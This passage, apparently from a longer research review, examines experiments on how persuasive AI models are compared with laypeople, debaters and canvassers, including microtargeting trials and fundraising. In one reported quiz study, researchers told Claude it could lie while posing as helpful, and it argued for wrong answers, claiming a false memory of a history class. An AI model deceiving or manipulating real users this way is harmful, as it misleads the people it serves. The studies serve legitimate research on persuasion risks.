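GPT-4 got these results even though participants who debated it identified it as an AI about three times in four. Those who debated a person did no better than chance at identifying their opponent. GPT-4's style probably gave it away, since it wrote more analytically than people did and used "I" less. Participants gave their guesses only after the debate, so some may have realized late, or only when they saw the question.

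It is unclear how GPT-4 used the personal data. The researchers compared the texts it wrote with and without the six facts on features such as emotional words, pronouns and readability, and found hardly any difference. They may have missed differences in the choice of arguments. The trial used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 with a simple prompt, and the researchers expected that richer data or better prompts could produce stronger effects. Later trials have tested part of this expectation, with disappointing results for personalization.

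### Larger trials that found little gain

The first large test appeared a year before the published version of the debate trial. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words to 8,587 Americans on one of four political issues. Some participants read a generic message. Others read a message tailored to them using one to nine correct facts from a list of ten that included religion, occupation and party. A third group read messages tailored to incorrect facts, and a control group read nothing.

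The generic messages shifted attitudes by 6.20 percentage points and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, but the difference was not significant. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Each extra personal fact given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which could well be due to chance.

Messages tailored to wrong facts shifted attitudes by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic messages. Tailoring itself therefore seems to make messages less persuasive, perhaps because an argument aimed at one kind of person leaves out points that would appeal to everyone. Messages tailored to correct facts recovered a little over half of the loss, although the difference between right and wrong facts was not significant on its own.

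*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from two American experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and the other with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Both generic and tailored messages from GPT-4 shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so they might have missed a smaller gain from tailoring.

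A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found an effect of personalization. It covered conversations between language models and 76,977 people in Britain, and tested three kinds of personalization. The simplest put the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, into the prompt. Another trained the model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same data to train a second model, which chose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

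Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. This is the best evidence so far that personalization helps an AI persuader, but only very little. Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that personalization might work better in a conversation than in a single message. The gain was tiny even in conversations, which weakens that explanation for the earlier results.

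The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, by contrast, describes early experiments as casting doubt on AI microtargeting and newer findings as more favorable. This is a fair account of whether an effect exists, since the *Science* study detected a gain that earlier trials were too small to find, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the gain is large.

### Trials that found a larger one

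Work by Matz and colleagues is the usual counterexample. In four studies with 1,788 participants, ChatGPT wrote ads and appeals to suit people's personality, political ideology or moral values. The prompts were very short, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and people high in openness to experience preferred the one written for them. Matching on agreeableness never worked. In one study, participants one standard deviation higher in extraversion were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the ad for extraverts.

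The results were weaker in a stricter test, in which each of 320 participants saw only one iPhone ad and one political speech. Matched messages still received higher ratings, but their effect on how much people would pay for the phone or give to the politician was small and not significant.

Participants' preference for matched ads largely persisted when Matz and colleagues told them that an AI had written the ads for different personalities, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on hiding the tailoring.

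In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky also used ChatGPT to adapt political ads to people's personalities, and found that the matched ads were slightly more persuasive. Older evidence from outside politics also supports tailoring. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 57 studies of printed health materials found that those tailored to readers were better at changing health behavior.

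Trials published in 2026 have not settled whether personal information helps. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both studies, appeals written for a different kind of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones, much as in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

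*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people dealt with a fictional situation they had no opinions about, while an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. Some versions of the assistant used personal context, some had a warm tone, and some had both. The neutral version without personal context was the most persuasive. University of Zurich researchers also tested personalization on r/ChangeMyView, where the AI tried to persuade forum users rather than paid participants.

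### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared messages that matched a person with messages that didn't, while Hackenburg and Margetts mainly compared matched messages with generic ones. A persuader deciding whether to collect personal data needs the second comparison, because the alternative to a tailored message is a good generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's data, correctly tailored messages look more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but less persuasive than generic ones. Matz and colleagues did compare personalized ads with generic ones in their last study, and they count it as further evidence for personalization, but those ads were for consumer products (sneakers and a weekend in Rome).

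Matz and colleagues also measured different outcomes, mostly ratings and stated willingness to pay rather than attitude change. An extravert can like a phone ad about parties without becoming more interested in the phone. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI's style changed trust or empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

The researchers have argued mainly about what the AI should know about its opponent. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits, so a null result was to be expected. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) call this objection puzzling, because decades of political science show that party, race and age shape political attitudes. They add that campaigns can obtain such facts, unlike personality scores. They also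 say that they never claimed AI personalization cannot work.

The objection has some merit, but more data doesn't automatically help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it tended to address the traits one after another instead of combining them, so they used only each person's most distinctive trait. And the *Science* study gave its models people's own explanations of their views, which should be more useful than a personality score for arguing about politics.

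A more basic limit applies however much the AI knows. Personalization can only help if different people respond best to different arguments:

gain = average effect of each person's best argument − effect of the best single argument for everyone

In a hypothetical example, an economic argument moves half the population by 9 points and the other half by 7, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves people by 8 points on average. A persuader who always picks the more effective argument for each person averages 9, a gain of 1 point. A persuader who picks correctly three times in four averages 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 = 8.5, a gain of half a point, which is close to what the *Science* study found. A persuader who always picks wrong averages 7, which is worse than not tailoring at all. If the economic argument instead moves everyone by 9, even perfect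 knowledge of each person adds nothing to the effect.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that most political messages affect different groups in similar ways. They also suggest that GPT-4 might represent a group's views inaccurately, or represent its most common opinion accurately but apply it to every member. In the second case, a message to a Democrat who disagrees with most Democrats would appeal to views that person doesn't hold.

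There is also evidence that the models hardly change their arguments when they tailor a message. Argyle and colleagues compared the texts from their experiments and found that the tailored messages were presented differently from the generic ones but made largely the same core arguments. If the generic argument was already the best available, the models could improve little except the wording by tailoring it.

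None of this explains why personal data seemed to help so much in the GPT-4 debates. One possible reason is that each stage was limited to one or two sentences. With at most six sentences in a debate, choosing the right argument for the listener may matter a great deal, whereas a model with more room can make several arguments and let each listener pick the most convincing. No published trial appears to have tested this, but an experiment that varied the length limit could do so fairly cheaply.

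Chance probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. In the linear analysis, personalized GPT-4 outperformed human debaters by 0.36 points, and the odds ratios suggest that about two-thirds of this lead came from the personal data. That would be about 0.24 points on a scale that spans four points, or 6 percentage points, around 14 times the gain in the *Science* study. But with 150 debates per condition, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 3.5 percentage points, so a trial of that size could not detect a gain of half a percentage point. If the true gain were that small, any statistically significant estimate would be many times too large.

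The two scales are not strictly comparable, and GPT-4's opponents were defending a position while the British participants were not. Still, 0.43 points is a much better estimate than 6 of how much knowing a person's demographics and stated opinion adds to an AI's persuasiveness in a political conversation.

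## AI against ordinary people paid to persuade

Whether AI is more persuasive than humans depends on which humans it faces and how hard they try. The human debaters in the GPT-4 trial earned nothing extra for changing an opponent's mind. A debater paid a flat fee may type a line or two and wait for time to run out, so beating that person is weak evidence that an AI is skilled at persuasion.

A bonus for successful persuasion can get people to read the question carefully and keep arguing, but it can't give them knowledge they lack or make them type faster. If AI still wins, lack of effort is a less likely explanation, though the AI's advantage may come from knowledge or speed rather than better arguing.

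AI's lead can vary considerably with the opponent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, AI led randomly chosen British crowd workers by 8.2 percentage points. The workers earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top 10%. The same AI systems led the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. This group earned twice as much per hour, plus about £8 per conversation, but they also had more practice, so the extra money may explain little of the difference. Expert opponents narrowed the gap further but didn't close it.

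### A quiz with bonuses on both sides

The main test of AI against people who could earn a bonus is the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. It first appeared in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author. The revised version adds a second AI model, and its title now begins with "When".

On 10 February 2025, 1,242 Americans took part online. They were randomly assigned roles, 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each quiz taker answered ten questions in total, drawn from three kinds. Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one. In one, quiz takers chose whether the Incan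 or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" civilization lacked writing. Forecasting questions were about events two weeks away, such as rain in Phoenix, so nobody could look up the answer.

Persuaders had to argue for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They saw the correct answers to the trivia and illusion questions. For forecasts they saw the recent trend, which the researchers treated as the correct answer when they scored compliance. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. They had two to three minutes per question, and the two sides took turns writing.

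The researchers told Claude that this was a game its partner had agreed to, that it could lie, and that it should always pretend to be helping. They also asked for short, casual messages with occasional typos. In one chat, Claude insisted that Darwin's ship was HMS *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said it was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. The researchers link part of Claude's success to words that express certainty, such as "absolutely", though other research points to the amount of information instead.

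Every participant received £5 for roughly half an hour. The 50 most persuasive humans each received another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner and the 25 most accurate without one. The average persuader therefore had about a one-in-seven chance of a bonus, which gave it an expected value of £1.41, or 14 pence per question. Liu and colleagues call their human benchmark "highly incentivized", which seems overstated. They also offered every human persuader the chance of a bonus, so they could not measure how much the money helped.

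A later experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* paid its human persuaders by the hour, with no bonus. GPT-5 succeeded on 83% of questions and the humans on 65%, a much wider gap than Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz. But the model was newer and the questions were harder, so the lack of a bonus may explain little of the difference.

### How the persuaders changed quiz scores

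Claude's lead in compliance had a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 10.6 points. It was 3.5 points when persuaders argued for the correct answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one. The effect on accuracy followed the same pattern:

| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner pushed the correct answer | Accuracy when the partner pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
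| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

Averaged over both columns, people whose partner misled them half the time did no better than people working alone. They scored 70.2% with a human partner and 68.8% with Claude, compared with 70.2% alone.

Claude had more room to lower quiz takers' scores than to raise them, so its larger effect in the wrong direction doesn't mean that it was better at misleading people than at helping them. Quiz takers working alone missed only about 30% of the questions, so a truthful persuader could add at most about 30 percentage points, while a deceptive one could take away about 70. Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss.

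The AI's lead over humans in truthful persuasion is the least robust of these results. When the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly, the lead shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. The lead in deceptive persuasion stayed at almost 10 points.

A follow-up with 559 new participants used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful persuasion by DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points compared with a new solo group, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from February on the trivia and illusion questions. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when arguing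 for wrong answers, where compliance was 34.7%, compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but it suggests that not every leading model of the time could reliably beat ordinary people offered a small bonus.

### The AI's lead faded during the quiz

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders. That lead then shrank by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points on the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by then. The human persuaders' success did not change.

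Compliance with Claude fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers, by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for correct ones, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% afterward. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

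Prejudice against machines seems an unlikely explanation. Although 91% of Claude's partners recognized it as an AI, about half of the people with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI. They complied as much as the rest of that group and showed no decline when their partner pushed wrong answers. Claude's style may have made its attempts at persuasion easier to notice. A later Claude model used to analyze the chats counted an average of 5.3 repetitive habits of phrasing in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the humans'.

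*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises doubts about how far this protection goes. Participants discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which in one condition argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, the AI that had been wrong persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, compared with 95% for an AI that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

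Liu and colleagues' quiz takers also didn't see the answers until the end, so the two results seem to conflict. One likely reason is that the quiz was easier. People working alone got 70% of its questions right, compared with 49% in the later experiments, so quiz takers could catch more errors by themselves. The experiment without feedback also had only 128 participants, too few to detect a decline of one or two points per question.

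Both studies found that a poor track record reduces an AI's persuasiveness more than a human's. In the contest between GPT-5 and people paid by the hour, participants saw the correct answers as they went along. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For the human persuaders, the figures were 51% and 45%.

### Can a conversation be compared with a video?

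A team at Yale University compared AI with another kind of human persuasion, the campaign video, and at first found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale toward more generous policies for immigrants, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them 0.35 points. A second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The ads did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.06 points, and tied with the AI on the share of people who supported the policy.

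The AI won the next comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 with 12,988 participants and four newer models. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Chatting with an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while a 43-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

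The evidence on the other issue, a higher minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human-made ad with a blank page, so the team used the ad's result from their 2025 study. It had shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which they adjusted to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The AI's effect was 13.6 points, higher than both figures. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 but had no human comparison, so the claim that AI beats campaign ads rests on one direct comparison and one that relies on the 2025 result. Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and Grok was the least.

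Even in the direct comparison, the chatbots and the video differed in several ways. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, and a chat could last more than eight minutes. A 43-second video has room for about 93 words at 130 words a minute. A chatbot could also ask what worried someone and respond to it, while the video had a human face and voice. The experiment had no group that chatted with a person in the same window, and that person might have done as well as the AI. The control group watched an unrelated video instead of having a neutral chat, so any effect of chatting itself also counted in the AI's favor.

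The comparison would still be useful to a campaign choosing between ads and chatbots. But the quiz is much stronger evidence that AI argues better than people, because its AI and human persuaders used the same chat format.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the AI's win. The three-minute video in the earlier study had raised support for the same tuition policy by about 13 points, no more than the 43-second video did later. Chen and colleagues credit the general progress of the models, which is plausible but untested. The chatbots in the 2025 study were instructed to emphasize listening and rapport, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words. The newer ones had different instructions and wrote more than twice as much. The new experiment didn't include an older model, so its results can't separate the effect of better models from the effects of longer messages or different instructions.

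### What an average of zero means

The Yale team's 2025 experiments and the first version of the quiz study are both part of the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which appeared in December 2025. Its seven studies supplied 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants. The common scale for all of them is a standardized difference called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (AI's average − humans' average) / standard deviation

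The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary within the groups. *J* corrects for small samples and is almost exactly 1 in large ones. In the quiz, the standard deviation of compliance was about 20 points, so Claude's lead of 7.6 points gives a *g* of about 0.38.

The pooled *g* of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.048 to 0.093. On the quiz's scale, this would equal an average AI lead of 0.4 points, with a plausible range from a human lead of 1 point to an AI lead of 1.8 points.

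The individual results differed much more than this narrow interval might suggest. Some scatter is inevitable, because each study samples different people. A statistic called *I*² estimates the share that reflects real differences between the contests:

*I*² = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + typical sampling variance)

The proportion here was 76%, which doesn't show how large the real differences were. A rough calculation from the published interval, treating all 12 comparisons as equally precise, suggests that the true difference in another contest of this kind could easily lie anywhere from −0.2, a clear win for people, to 0.3, a clear win for the AI.

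An average near zero can therefore include both AI defeats and AI victories. If an early model trails people by 0.2 and a later one leads by 0.2, the average is zero. The meta-analysis combined contests as different as these. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When the researchers added the studies in chronological order, the earliest ones put AI slightly behind, and later ones raised the average to about zero.

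The meta-analysis is less informative about why AI won or lost. Model, format and subject did not individually explain the variation in results. A combined analysis favored conversations over single messages, but it is not very reliable because it estimated six numbers from only 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. Its estimates also imply a *g* of about −0.07 for the quiz, whereas Liu and colleagues' figures give 0.38. It is unclear how Hölbling and colleagues entered that result, though using 0.38 would probably raise the pooled average by only a few hundredths.

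The age of the evidence matters more. The meta-analysis's literature search ended on 22 May 2025, three months before the first experiment in the Yale benchmark and about a year before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results. The newest model it covers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An updated version would include several large AI victories and almost certainly have a higher average.

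## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Beating crowd workers who hope for a small bonus leaves open how AI would fare against people who persuade for a living or have won championships at it. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), looked for the strongest human opponents they could find and paid them to win. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026. In Study 1 the AI's opponents were laypeople and elite debaters. In Study 3 they were professional canvassers arguing about the same political issues, and in Study 4 they were canvassers raising money for charity. (Study 2 brought the debaters back after coaching and also tested a slowed-down AI.)

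The results first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The November version's title limits the claim to "text-based dialogue", and some of the figures changed.

### How the conversations worked

The team recruited persuadees through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. For four hours a day, the human persuaders and the AI models were online at the same time. Each persuadee rated a policy stance from 0 to 100 on arrival, and the software immediately assigned them at random to an AI, a human persuader or the control group's neutral chat. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

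The two sides then alternated messages. A conversation could last up to ten turns, each a message from the persuadee and a reply, and persuadees could leave after the second turn. The typical conversation had six or seven turns and took 14 minutes. Persuadees then rated the stance again. They could come back for up to five conversations, each on a different issue.

There were ten stances, each with a cost built into its wording. One was that Britain should keep its monarchy despite the expense to the public and the lack of an elected head of state. The others were:

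- returning objects such as the Parthenon Marbles
- abolishing the two-child benefit cap
- allowing more immigrants
- legalizing assisted suicide
- banning social media for under-16s
- backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory
- imposing tougher penalties on protesters who block roads
- protecting controversial speech at universities
- raising the state pension age

The debaters chose these ten stances by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Every other group had to argue for the same ten, so any advantage from the choice of issues would have gone to the debaters.

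The studies used six AI models in total: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the political issues, the researchers instructed all of them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's earlier *Science* study. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, though he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

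To estimate each group's effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model of this form:

final attitude = starting attitude + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee

The term for the persuader accounts for some people being more persuasive than others. Without it, the model would treat 1,030 conversations by 56 debaters as 1,030 independent tests of debaters in general, and the results would look more precise than they are.

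### A tournament to find the best amateurs

Some amateur forecasters consistently outperform their peers in prediction tournaments, and the researchers wondered whether the same was true of persuasion. Before Study 1, they held a three-week, four-round elimination tournament on the same platform and with the same task. In it, 1,154 Prolific workers, representative of the UK population, held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. After each round, the workers with the highest estimated ability advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to Study 1, and 87 competed as "Selected Laypeople".

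A tournament like this partly rewards luck. Competitors averaged about eight conversations each, so a mediocre persuader could advance by drawing a few easily persuaded partners. The researchers measured the winners again in Study 1 with new persuadees, so luck in the tournament could not inflate those results. In that study, the winners moved people 2.5 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, though the winners also had more practice and better pay.

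### The debaters and canvassers

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters had competed for an average of nearly nine years, and they had three weeks' notice of the task and about eight hours of paid research time. The 19 canvassers in Study 3 came from a British firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

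The debaters and Selected Laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone 60% as persuasive would receive £9. These two groups and the canvassers competed for four prizes, from £250 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Pay | Effect against control | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
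| Random laypeople | 132 | None | £12 an hour; £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice; 13 practice conversations | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
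| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour; prizes | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved people by about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Even the lower end of the interval for the difference puts the AI three points ahead.

The champion debaters did only 1.1 points better than the best crowd workers, and the professional canvassers did slightly worse than those workers. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the three groups confidently. Much of what makes someone a champion debater or a good canvasser may not carry over to a typed conversation with one stranger.

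The debaters' task differed from the debate Natarajan won against Project Debater because they had no opponent to rebut. Competitive debaters train to take apart an opponent's speech in front of judges, so their defeat here doesn't show who would win on stage.

### Why there are two figures for the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues also report a lead of 6.0 points over the same debaters. The two figures use different sets of AI conversations.

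For the 4.6, the statistical model treats the AI conversations from Studies 1, 2 and 3 as one group with one average effect. For the 6.0, the AI has a separate effect in each study, so the debaters' result is set against that of the AI models they actually competed with in Study 1. Assuming that the debaters' own effect is about the same in both calculations, the arithmetic is:

AI in all three studies: 12.9 − 8.3 = 4.6

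AI in Study 1: 14.3 − 8.3 = 6.0

The AI was therefore more persuasive in Study 1 than it was on average across the three studies. The models changed between studies, which may partly explain the difference. The people being persuaded also changed.

The bonuses fit the higher figure, 14.3 points. The average bonus was £8.50 out of £15, which implies that the debaters were about 57% as effective as the AI. Their 8.3 points are 58% of 14.3 but 64% of 12.9.

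The 6.0-point gap is the better measure of how the debaters did against their opponents, because the software was randomly assigning persuadees between them and that AI at the time. The 4.6-point gap is more cautious and allows all four human groups to be compared with a single benchmark. The coached debaters in Study 2 trailed by 4.1 points on the study-by-study calculation, which should be compared with the 6.0, so coaching appears to have narrowed the gap by about two points. Comparing the 4.1 with the 4.6 would mistakenly put the improvement at half a point.

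### Looking for one person who could win

The best debater in a group can win even if the group loses on average, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since the 43 coached debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI's effect. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's.

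This is less conclusive than it sounds, because each person held few conversations. The debaters averaged about 18 in Study 1 and the random laypeople about eight. With so little data, a high personal average is mostly luck, and the researchers' method corrects for this by pulling each estimate toward the average of the person's group:

estimate = group average + *w* × (own average − group average)

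*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *τ* is how much persuaders in the group truly differ, *σ* is how much results vary from one conversation to the next, and *n* is the number of conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *τ* is 2 points, *σ* is 20 and *n* is 18. Then *w* is 4 / (4 + 22.2), or about 0.15. If a debater's conversations went 10 points better than the other debaters', the adjusted estimate would put that debater only 1.5 points ahead. This adjustment is sensible, but it means that even a truly exceptional persuader would have struggled to score above the AI.

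When the researchers reran the analysis without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been as good as the AI, so these three are not evidence that anyone was better, though they don't rule it out. Giving the best few persuaders several hundred more conversations each would be a much better test.

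The researchers also estimate that a new persuader drawn at random from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. This estimate depends on how well their statistical model describes the top of the range of ability, where they have hardly any data.

### Results by issue and type of person

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Even the smallest lead was statistically significant, so no single topic explains the overall result. The AI led when arguing for both more immigration and tougher penalties for protesters, which makes it less likely that it won only because one side of British politics is easier to argue for.

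The researchers also used 14 demographic, political and psychological traits to divide the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups. The AI's lead was significant in 45 of them. Only how much people agreed at the start and how much they knew about the issue clearly changed the size of the lead. It was 7.0 points among people with less knowledge and 5.4 among those with more, so knowing the subject seems to offer a little protection from the AI's advantage.

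Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of those who switched may have moved only from just below the middle of the scale to just above it.

### Raising money for Save the Children

Study 4 measured how much of the £1 bonus participants donated, rather than their attitudes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and held 1,020 conversations, with a median length of ten minutes.

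Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent performer in the earlier studies. The researchers told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, an approach that had been effective in earlier work at getting people to act.

In the November version, the AI's lead over the canvassers is 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or 14.7 pence per persuadee. The June version reported a lead of 10.8 points, a figure that still appears elsewhere, for example in Clark's newsletter. The AI clearly wins by either estimate, and the June confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1 includes the November figure.

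The headline claim that AI was "more than 3x more effective" comes from dividing the AI's effect by the canvassers' effect, both measured against the control group. A threefold ratio and a lead of 14.7 pence together imply that the canvassers added about 7 pence at most. In the June figures, they added 6.4 pence, with an interval from 0.0 to 12.8. Because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero, the ratio is very uncertain, and the lead in pence is much more reliable.

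The June version also breaks down the AI's lead over the canvassers. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence larger. The comparison of gift sizes is less reliable because the AI and the canvassers may have persuaded different kinds of people to donate.

Persuadees also rated their partners on seven techniques that might encourage giving, and the AI scored higher on every one. The largest gaps were for helping people make a specific plan to give (15.0 points) and building up from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points). The researchers had not told the AI to use either technique. The model may have applied a range of fundraising techniques without instructions, but people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it more highly, and persuadees did find the AI more enjoyable to talk to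 and more empathetic.

Beating professional fundraisers at raising money for their own cause is impressive, but the conditions were very different from canvassing in person. A street canvasser has to stop people, hold their attention, and ask them to give their own money. In this study, participants were already in the chat, and the pound they were asked to donate came from the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for large or recurring donations.

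### Were the humans at a disadvantage?

Canvassers normally work face to face and debaters give speeches, but in a text box neither can use their voice, and canvassers can't read a person's expression. The researchers reply that text is an important medium too. Political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers hold two-way text conversations with voters. The researchers also cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video calls made no difference.

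Those studies don't test experienced canvassers in person, so they can't rule out that typing made the canvassers less persuasive. The tournament provides better evidence, because the Selected Laypeople had earned their places by being good at this kind of text conversation, and the AI still led them by 5.6 points. Unfamiliarity with typing therefore can't account for the AI's whole lead, though it may explain why the canvassers did no better than amateurs.

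The platform also disabled copying and pasting. Without that rule, persuaders could easily have had a chatbot write their replies, and the study would have compared AI with AI. But the rule also stopped debaters from pasting in paragraphs from their eight hours of research. This probably hurt their performance, because the AI's lead seems to depend heavily on how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words in Study 1, and when the researchers limited its speed and length in Study 2, it only tied with the coached debaters. It would be interesting to test the AI against debaters who could paste from a well-organized file of evidence.

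The AI's instructions also gave it an advantage that money could not offset. They came from earlier research, with tens of thousands of participants, on which strategies persuade people in chats like these. The human persuaders in Study 1 relied on their own judgment and received no feedback on how well they were doing. The debaters saw the AI's instructions only during coaching, and the coaching did not significantly improve their results.

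Persuadees may also have behaved differently because they guessed that their partner was an AI. A reply of nearly 300 words that starts to appear in under a second is a strong clue. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were more persuaded as a result.

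If the same thing happened in the British studies, part of the AI's lead came from what persuadees believed about their partner rather than from better arguments. The earlier quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is evidence against this, since people who mistook a human partner for an AI complied no more than others did. But that result may not apply here, because quiz questions have right answers, and immigration and the monarchy are closer to Tomaino's topics. Researchers should test this explanation directly, for example by telling half of the persuadees truthfully who their partner is.

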